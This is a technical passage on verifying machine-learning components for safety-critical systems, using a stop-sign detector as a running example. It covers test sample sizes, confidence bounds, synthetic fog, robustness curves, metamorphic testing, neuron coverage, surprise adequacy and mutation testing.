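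An overall score on such data doesn't estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. Suppose fog accounts for 2% of driving but 30% of the verification images, and the detector misses signs in 3% of clear frames and 15% of foggy ones. Its miss rate on the whole set is 6.6%, above the safety target's maximum of 5%. Weighted by how often fog occurs, the rate is about 3.2%, which is within the limit. Neither overall rate shows the 15% miss rate in fog, so verifiers need to report the miss rate for each condition separately. They can estimate a rate for ordinary driving only if they know how common each condition is.

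Realism also depends on where the images were taken. The stop-sign team starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of traffic sign, taken in Germany, for a car that will drive in the UK. The team checks that the German camera has the same resolution as the car's and performs comparably, and removes signs that are not used on UK roads. These steps cannot supply images that are missing from the German set. Roadside signs usually appear on the left of the image in the UK, where traffic keeps left, but mostly on the right in Germany. A detector trained on these images might depend on that position. If the verification images are also German, the test will not reveal the problem, even if independent people assembled them.

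### Synthetic rain and fog

Real pictures of rare conditions are hard to obtain, so the stop-sign team alters existing ones. It adds fog with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI. People check a random sample of the generated images. The verification set also includes altered images where real ones are unavailable.

Verifiers need to start with pictures that the developers never had, because a picture from the development data with fog added is still a near-duplicate of the original. They should also use a different fog model from the developers, because the detector may have learned to cope with that particular artificial fog.

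The simplest haze models blend every pixel towards white by the same proportion. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a sign 80 metres away may be easier to see in the artificial image than in real fog. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to identify such gaps between simulation and reality and to show that they do not affect safety. Inspecting a sample can show that the images look plausible, but not that the detector responds to them as it would to real fog. A team could test this by comparing the detector's miss rate on the real foggy images it has with its miss rate on artificial ones of similar density. If the rates differ substantially, the artificial images are weak evidence about real fog.

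### Covering the operating domain

The robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector lists six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 sign types in every combination would require 74,304 images, more than the whole German collection. The team may be able to rule out some combinations as physically impossible, but it should record which ones and why.

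Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that most failures come from one condition or from a few acting together. The most common form is pairwise testing, in which every level of each feature appears at least once with every level of every other feature. A single test can cover many pairs. For example, a picture with heavy rain, light fog and a damaged sign covers rain with fog, rain with damage and fog with damage. The minimum number of tests depends on the features with the most levels. Rain and fog have four levels each, which gives 16 pairs, and each test can include only one of them, so at least 16 tests are needed.

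| What must appear at least once | Number to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every single level | 21 | 4 |
| Every pair of levels | 183 | At least 16 |
| Every set of three levels | 847 | At least 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Sixteen tests would leave 1,712 of the full combinations untried. Each test contains 20 sets of three levels, so 16 tests can cover at most 320 of the 847 such sets. A pairwise set could include dense fog in the dark, dense fog with a half-hidden sign, and a half-hidden sign in the dark, yet never include all three conditions together. The domain experts wanted to test this kind of combination, so a sensible plan would add their cases to the pairwise set. Each test is a set of conditions, and measuring a miss rate under those conditions takes many pictures.

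Even all 1,728 combinations would cover only the features and levels that someone chose to list. Glare at 45 degrees, for example, falls between two levels. An earlier road-sign example by Hawkins and colleagues includes snow, time of day, and signs up to 70% hidden. The stop-sign list omits snow and time of day, and its signs are at most 50% hidden. A team could therefore cover the entire stop-sign list without testing the detector in snow.

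No tool can yet determine whether such a list, or the data behind it, is good enough. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis produced for the agency in 2024, describes trials of methods for judging whether data is complete and representative. Most were not designed to measure these properties directly, and none could separate the factors that affect them. The contractors found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but all still "require rigorous expert analysis".

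## How many tests support a claim about failure rates

A detector that misses 2% of stop signs on the road still has about a 13% chance of finding the sign in all of 100 independent test images. To support a claim about a failure rate, a team needs enough tests that a worse model would probably have failed at least one.

### When every test passes

Let p be the failure rate that the team wants to rule out. A model that fails at rate p will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses α, the largest chance it will accept of passing such a model, and runs enough tests to satisfy:

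> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

The confidence of the claim is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, the rule requires 299 tests to claim a failure rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. For a small failure rate p, the number of tests required at this confidence is close to 3/p.

Having 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% means that a model failing at 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. If a laboratory tested twenty models that all failed at exactly 1%, on average one would pass. People often misread 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

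The rule also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail at least one test about a quarter of the time. A sensible test plan therefore allows for some failures.

### When some tests fail

Suppose the model fails k of n tests. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, p_U, is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

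> Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. Each failure raises the number of tests needed for the same claim at 95% confidence:

| Failures seen | To claim below 5% | To claim below 1% | To claim below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
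| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The stop-sign detector is allowed to miss the sign in at most 5% of frames. Suppose it misses 40 signs in 1,000 independent test images. The observed miss rate is 4%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 5.2%, so the test has not ruled out an unacceptable rate. The lower bound, calculated in the same way, is about 3.0%, so the test has not shown a violation either. The verifiers should record the result as inconclusive. They could record the requirement as met if the detector missed 38 or fewer of the 1,000 signs, and as violated if it missed 63 or more.

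The team must choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because the table allows one failure in that many tests. A model with a 1% failure rate then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Correlated frames and wrong labels

These formulas assume that the tests are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. A common correction gives the effective number of independent tests:

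> n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of frames in each approach to a sign, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same approach. ρ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all the frames in an approach succeed or fail together.

Suppose a team tests a detector on 3,000 frames, 30 from each of 100 approaches, and it misses none. If the frames were independent, the team could claim a miss rate below 0.1%. If the correlation ρ between frames from the same approach is 0.5, the effective sample is only 194, and the team can claim only a miss rate below about 1.5%. If ρ is 1, the effective sample is 100 and the limit rises to about 3%. Taking a thousand frames from each approach would not help much, because with ρ = 0.5 the effective sample can never exceed 200. The team cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses, so the safest course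 is to count each approach as one test.

Mean average precision needs a different method because it is calculated from all the detections together, so individual images do not pass or fail and the binomial formula does not apply. A team can use a bootstrap instead. If it has 60 drives, it picks 60 at random with replacement, recalculates the score on their images, and repeats this a few thousand times. If 95% of the scores are at least 0.88, then 0.88 is an approximate lower bound, and a detector that scored 0.93 overall would not yet have met a requirement of 0.90.

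The team should resample whole drives because images from one drive share the same weather, camera and streets. Resampling single images would treat them as independent and make the bound too optimistic. The bootstrap is unreliable with only five or six drives, and it can never reveal a problem that did not occur on any drive.

Wrong labels can also hide failures. Suppose the people labelling the images overlook half of the signs that the detector misses, because the paint is faded. Those misses aren't counted, so 299 tests with no recorded misses would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 2%. The team would need about 600 such tests to claim a rate below 1%.

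For some components, even a careful observer cannot tell what the correct output was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, the record doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't intervened, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

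### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

The formulas also assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will meet in use, which deliberately difficult verification data is not. A team can still estimate an operational rate, with an upper bound, by weighting the results for each condition. If wᵢ is the share of driving that takes place in condition i, and pᵢ is the miss rate in that condition, the overall rate is:

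> p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose the tests are independent and give these results:

| Condition | Share of driving | Tests | Misses | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.2% |
| Rain | 8% | 500 | 25 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Fog | 2% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 21.2% |

The weighted rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 15% = 2.5%. Each upper bound has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. Weighting the bounds in the same way gives an overall upper bound of 3.9%, which is below the 5% limit.

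This result depends on the weights. If the car went to a region where fog made up 10% of driving and clear weather 82%, the estimate would rise to 3.5% and the upper bound to 5.3%. The team could then no longer claim that the same detector met the target.

Testing every condition separately soon requires a very large number of tests. The stop-sign requirement lists 1,728 combinations of conditions. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 299 × 1,728 = 516,672 independent tests, all without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% everywhere would still miss at least one sign in about 447 of the combinations, which the team would then have to test further. To be 95% confident in all 1,728 claims at once, the team would need 1,040 tests per combination, or about 1.8 million in total. Most teams will have to group combinations and should explain why they expect the detector to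 perform similarly within each group.

### The limit on testing for very rare failures

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

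Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and those testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software, but they treated the program as a black box, so the calculation applies equally to a neural network.

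They also considered two ways to shorten the test. The first was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a model to records from six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining faults appear less often as testing goes on. The second was to run the tests faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If the system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. A model that reads medical scans is much closer to the system with few inputs, but the team would still have to find and label enough independent patients.

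Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the assessor starts with no knowledge and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An assessor who wants to claim a higher probability must have good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

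A good development process can add to the confidence gained from testing, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it adds less than engineers might hope. If a process has succeeded on all of n past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Combining this evidence with a long test without failures increases the final confidence, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

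### Starting from prior evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor can rarely justify so much detail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor only for a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate. The method then finds the prior belief that fits these statements and gives the least support to the claim.

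When there are no failures, that worst case is simple. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above p, the limit to be ruled out. These are the two rates that the test has most trouble telling apart. For 95% confidence, the number of clean tests is then:

> n ≥ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim that a car is at least as safe, with no prior evidence, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

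The same formula works for more modest claims. Suppose a team aimed for a detector miss rate of 0.1% and wants to show that the rate is below 1%. With 90% prior confidence that it reached its goal, the team needs 83 clean tests instead of the 299 required by the ordinary rule. With 50%, it needs 326. The saving depends almost entirely on this prior confidence, θ, so the team has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor has much less reason to begin at 90% for a neural network with no such backup.

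Failures greatly increase the amount of testing the conservative method requires. To claim a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers after 43 fatalities, the ordinary method required about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it is. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst case from one calculation in another, because the belief that is most pessimistic about one measure of reliability can be optimistic about a different one.

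Salako and Muhammad extended the method to classifiers that can fail by either raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They considered a monitor that had run long enough without a failure to justify 95% confidence and then failed once. A finite number of further successes could restore the assessor's confidence if the log recorded only that a failure had occurred. But if the log also recorded the type of failure, and the assessor had stated only a lower bound on the total failure rate, confidence fell to zero and no number of successes could restore it.

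This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor never raises false alarms and fails only by missing dangers. In that case, a single false alarm would prove that the monitor was not good. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a separate floor for each type of failure. The total collapse comes partly from worst-case reasoning, but it shows that a vague log can make a system look better than a detailed log would. Teams should record false alarms and missed dangers separately from the start.

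The calculations so far treat tests as independent. Salako and Muhammad call this assumption approximate at best for successive decisions by one car. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure will be followed by another. The assessor can then state how confident they are that the tests are correlated.

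### Estimating reliability region by region

Prior evidence about a neural network could come from its behavior around known inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, it estimates how often the model fails on random inputs and how likely inputs from that cell are to occur in operation. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the results gives an overall failure rate. The fog example used the same weighting, with weather conditions instead of cells.

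The first trial used an artificial problem with only two input numbers and 62,500 cells. Averaging the cells equally gave a failure rate of 0.30%. Weighting them by how often inputs fall in each raised it to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The paper gives an upper bound barely above 0.49%, but this appears to treat the listed variance as a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of nearly 0.9%.

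Labelling the cells is a more serious difficulty. Most contain no labelled data, so Dong and colleagues give each empty cell the label that the model itself predicts most often there. If the model is wrong throughout a cell, the method will count its answers as correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

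Images have far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compressed them to a few features and sampled regions around existing pictures. They applied this version to two standard image collections, to a simulated underwater vehicle, and to a small wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure rate in most of these cases. For the robot, it cut average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates indicated that it might have made the detector less reliable. The experiments show that a team can do the calculation on realistic images. They compared the estimates with test error and unweighted averages, and these comparisons cannot establish how well the estimates predict failures over long use.

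Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use larger regions that people can recognise, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each situation, using subjective logic, a form of probability that states how much of a judgement rests on evidence. If a detector succeeds r times and fails s times, the calculation is:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
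- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

These add up to 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half.

Herd and colleagues simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations, and the method recovered those rates after 5,000 trials. They then tested a detector on 10,000 images from a large driving collection. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, an overall success rate of 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people, which gave an expected success rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083. This result was almost invisible in the pooled figure. Combining the separate estimates for each situation also gave 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling had shown.

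The two overall rates agree because the researchers weighted each situation by how often it appeared in the images. A team assessing a real car would need weights from the roads where it will drive. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy result mainly as a reason to collect more data, but it is also evidence that the success rate is lower in fog. If the 22 observations are independent, a Clopper–Pearson bound puts that rate below about 42%, well short of the overall figure. The evidence is weaker if several of the people were in the same photograph, and the uncertainty of 0.083 would not reflect this because it depends only on the number of observations.

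The method also relies on correct descriptions of the conditions. When the researchers moved some clear-day results into the foggy group, the foggy group's expected success rate rose noticeably because it had few results. Adding more conditions makes such small groups common. For a combination with no test images, the calculation gives an expected success rate of 50% and an uncertainty of 1, so an assessor can at least see that the evidence is missing.

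## Testing robustness and judging whether the tests were enough

A miss rate measured in fog applies only to fog like that in the test images. In a robustness test, verifiers thicken the fog step by step to find where the model stops meeting its requirement.

### From a disturbance to a robustness curve

Verifiers first choose a disturbance that the system will meet in use. Hawkins focuses on fog for the stop-sign detector because it is particularly hard for the car's type of sensor. The aim is to show that the detector spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

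The type of image change tested can decide which model looks more robust. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared small networks that classify speed-limit signs. On one image, network 1B withstood arbitrary pixel changes three times as large as network 1A did, but 1A withstood more haze, failing at a level of 0.62 while 1B failed at 0.53.

These levels come from a formula that blends every pixel with the colour of the haze:

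> new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

The picture is unchanged at ε = 0 and is one flat colour at ε = 1. For each picture, DeepCert searches for the value of ε at which the classifier's answer becomes wrong. It tries 0.5, then 0.75 if the answer was right or 0.25 if it was wrong, and keeps halving the interval, which is narrower than 0.002 after nine halvings. Plotting the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly against ε gives a robustness curve. For a detector, the verifiers would recalculate average precision on the full set of pictures at each value of ε.

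The halving search can miss a failure. If a model is right at level 0.5 but wrong at 0.3, the search moves upwards and never tries 0.3. Formal verification can rule out such missed failures. Paterson and colleagues used it on 30 pictures, and it gave the same failure levels as the search.

The accuracy curves of different models can cross as haze increases. Network 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B in clear pictures (98.8% against 98.4%), but 3B was better once haze passed about 0.7. Accuracy on one class of sign hardly fell, because both networks assigned a blank picture to that class. A flat curve can therefore come from a default answer, so verifiers should check how a model classifies a blank picture.

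### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

Hawkins reports that the selected stop-sign detector keeps the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level (ε) of 0.5. Comparing this level with the requirement's undefined "low", "med" and "high" fog requires expressing both as visibility in metres. But Paterson and colleagues call ε only a "proxy" for haze density, and their formula contains no distance.

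A standard approximation from atmospheric optics gives a rough conversion. In uniform fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object fades exponentially with distance, and light scattered by the fog replaces it. If d is the distance to the sign and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, then:

> ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign at 80 m | Haze level for a sign at 20 m | Distance at which the level reaches 0.5 |
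|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.06 | 231 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 0.16 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.26 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.45 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.70 | 12 m |

The safety target requires detection from 80 metres. At that distance, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the haze between the car and the sign is within the tested range only when the car is within about 23 metres of the sign. The detector might still work from farther away, but the haze result is not evidence that it would.

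The conversion is only approximate because the original pictures may already contain some haze and cameras adjust brightness before storing an image. A team could calibrate the scale by photographing signs at known distances in fog of measured density, then finding the level of artificial fog that produces the same contrast. To support the comparison with human drivers, the team would also have to measure how well drivers see signs in the same conditions.

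The team should also allow for sampling error. If the score at haze level 0.5 only just reaches 0.90, the lower confidence bound will cross 0.90 at a lower haze level, and the team should claim that level instead. The result also applies only to haze. In the DeepCert experiments, network 3A was the most accurate over much of the haze range, but 3B was more robust to changes in contrast, so a team cannot infer performance in fog at dusk from separate curves for fog and darkness.

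### Metamorphic testing

A team can alter pictures to make as many tests as it likes, but labelling them all would be expensive. Metamorphic testing checks a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs, so it doesn't need the correct answer for either. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that sin(−0.7) equals −sin(0.7). For the stop-sign detector, moving the whole picture 20 pixels to the right should move the box by the same amount, and adding light fog should not make the detector miss a clearly visible sign.

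In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to three networks that steer a car from camera pictures. Adding rain or fog to a picture should barely change the steering angle. Requiring an identical angle would produce many false alarms, so they counted a violation only when the squared error on the altered picture was more than λ times the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. They measured both errors against the human driver's angle for the original picture, so this version still needs labels for the originals.

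DeepTest reports 6,339 violations with the tolerance λ set to 5, of which 130 were judged to be false alarms after the images were inspected. But 4,112 of the violations came from one network in fog, and these may all reflect the same weakness. The count also depends heavily on the tolerance. Violations in rain fell from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. If the published errors use the paper's scaled angles, λ = 5 allows errors of 12 to 18 degrees in a car whose maximum steering angle is 25 degrees, so serious errors could pass the test.

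The relation must also hold for the altered picture. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that many pictures generated by DeepTest were completely white but still labelled with the original steering angle, so a "failure" on one of them does not indicate a fault in the network.

Metamorphic testing cannot detect consistent mistakes. If a detector misses a faded sign in both clear weather and fog, its outputs agree and the test passes. Verifiers still need labelled images to find that failure.

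### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can test whether a car stops in time, which single pictures cannot show. A team can describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the car's speed, the light level and when a pedestrian steps into the road, then run it and record the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. A search algorithm varies the numbers, keeping changes that reduce the gap, until there is a collision or the computing budget runs out. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Abdessalem and colleagues, that used search to test a driver-warning system in critical situations, such as pedestrians moving in the dark.

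Search is useful because random trials often miss rare failures. If one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision, 1,000 random encounters have about a 99% chance of producing none. But since the search favors dangerous encounters, the share that end in collisions is not a crash rate. Finding no collision is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have reached a point where no small change makes the encounter more dangerous. The team should restart the search from many different encounters and record how many starting points it used.

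Engineers can check a simulated collision by repeating the encounter on a test track. If the collision happens there too, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator is crude. A simulated success is evidence about the road only if the simulator accurately reproduces the conditions that affect the model.

To establish that, a team can recreate recorded drives in the simulator and compare the detector's outputs on the real and simulated frames. It should compare the miss rate in each condition, the distance at which the detector first finds an object, and the length of each run of misses, because a long run can keep the car from braking. It should then repeat a sample of simulated encounters on the track, including some that the car handled safely. Repeating only the collisions would show whether the simulator overstates danger but not whether it understates it. If 30 randomly chosen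 encounters that were safe in simulation are also safe on the track, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of the simulator's safe results are wrong.

### Neuron coverage

A team has to decide when it has enough tests. Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, but this is almost useless for a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code for each network it examined, and proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

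Suppose a network has six neurons and two test images produce these activations, scaled from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image 1 activates A and D, and image 2 activates B and D. Together they cover three of the six neurons, or 50%. Coverage rises to 67% with a threshold of 0.25 and falls to 33% with a threshold of 0.75. The calculation does not depend on whether the network classified either image correctly.

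Pei and colleagues had reasons to think neuron coverage was a meaningful measure. Ten inputs ran all the code but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two images of different digits shared about 46 active neurons, while two images of the same digit shared about 74. This suggests that covering more neurons means testing more kinds of input. Their program altered inputs to raise coverage and make several networks disagree, and it found thousands of disagreements. In one experiment, adding the coverage goal made the altered images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. Tian and colleagues also used coverage to guide which altered images they chose, and raised coverage from 46% to 88% in one network.

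Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage produces better tests. They used eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. Starting with sets of 100 images, they applied two standard attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error. They added a term that rewarded more even activation across neurons, and varied the settings to produce 2,095 test sets. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that caused errors for each combination of network, attack and one of four thresholds.

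Only 2 of the 64 results were strong positive correlations (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural. In another experiment, the researchers started with 30 images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. This narrowed the range of the network's answers, and it classified 45% of the images as the digit 8, which tends to activate many neurons.

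These results are strong evidence against using coverage as a target, but the only defects were successful attacks, so the experiment does not show how coverage relates to ordinary errors. The added term also interfered with the attack. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, so some of the negative correlations may come from the method. One network had several positive correlations between 0.5 and 0.6, below the strict cut-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against maximising coverage for its own sake, but do not call it useless.

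An earlier critique, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), argues that the faults behind the more favourable results were probably found because the programs were searching for inputs that fool networks, not because coverage was high. Coverage can also miss combinations of features. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture containing both covers both neurons, so a team could reach full coverage without ever testing a stop sign on an empty road.

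### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed comparing each test input with the training data. They record the activations that each training input produces and treat them as a point in space. For a classifier, one version of the measure is:

> surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new input to the nearest training input of the class the model predicts, and b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. The surprise is a divided by b. If a is 2 and b is 8, the surprise is 0.25. If a is 6 and b is still 8, the surprise is 0.75, and the model has less support for its answer.

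To judge a whole test set, the team divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit into equal intervals and counts how many contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four intervals, inputs with surprise values of 0.25, 0.4, 0.75 and 1.8 cover three intervals, or 75%. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a model that classifies animals. But the team chooses the limit and the number of intervals, so it can change the score without adding a test.

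Kim, Feldt and Yoo reported that retraining on inputs with a wider range of surprise improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 77.5%. This supports using surprise to choose training data but does not show that a test set is adequate. Computing time was another obstacle. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021), Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella cut it by up to 97% and reproduced part of the original results. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that a team at the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because calculating surprise adequacy did not scale to its data.

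### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, engineers create faulty versions of a model, called mutants, to check whether the tests detect the faults. They might train one mutant with some wrong labels and another with a badly chosen setting. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Because training involves chance, engineers should train several copies of each version before attributing a difference to the fault.

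Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, made 101 mutants of an image classifier. The ordinary test images killed 44. A second set, altered too slightly to change the original model's predictions, killed 46. The difference is too small to establish which set is better, but the result contradicts an earlier assumption that the altered images must be the weaker tests.

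More than half of the mutants survived each test set. Some of the survivors may behave just like the original model, and no test could detect those, so a team cannot treat a score of 100% as the target. The score also depends on which faults the engineers thought to introduce. A test set that exposes bad training settings may still contain no faded stop signs. Kim and colleagues recommend using artificial faults mainly to compare coverage measures until researchers have a comprehensive collection of real ones.

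### How the measures fared in 2026

The same review examined neural coverage, a measure that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The measure uses the spread of activations instead of a threshold, so coverage can fall when a team adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring inputs that do not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

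Two of the reviewers helped invent surprise adequacy and still defend coverage as an idea. They argue that critics should not expect coverage to correlate with the number of faults found, because a set of extreme cases may expose many faults while covering little ordinary behaviour. This is a fair reply to some of the experiments, but a safety team needs some reason to believe that higher coverage makes dangerous failures less likely to go undetected. The reviewers themselves recommend evaluating measures on test sets that differ in how well they reveal faults.

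Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared the measures on a narrower task, choosing which unlabelled inputs people should label first. A good method puts the model's mistakes near the front of the queue. If N is the number of inputs and M the number of mistakes, the score is:

> 1 − (sum of the mistakes' positions) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

With ten inputs and mistakes in positions 1 and 3, the score is 0.85, or 85%. A random order gives about 50%. The simplest competitor ranks inputs by the model's highest class probability, starting with the lowest. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

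| Test images | Neuron coverage | Likelihood-based surprise | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects | 46.2 | 49.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, with noise, blur or weather effects | 48.2 | 49.9 | 70.0 |
| House numbers | 67.0 | 49.6 | 88.7 |
| House numbers, half of them attacked | 69.4 | 49.9 | 50.3 |

Across the study, coverage methods did worst and surprise methods only somewhat better. Simple uncertainty scores did much better on ordinary images, consistent with the title of *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). This pattern did not hold for attacked images, and one version of neuron coverage had the best score of all on attacked images of house numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks may happen to activate unusual neurons.

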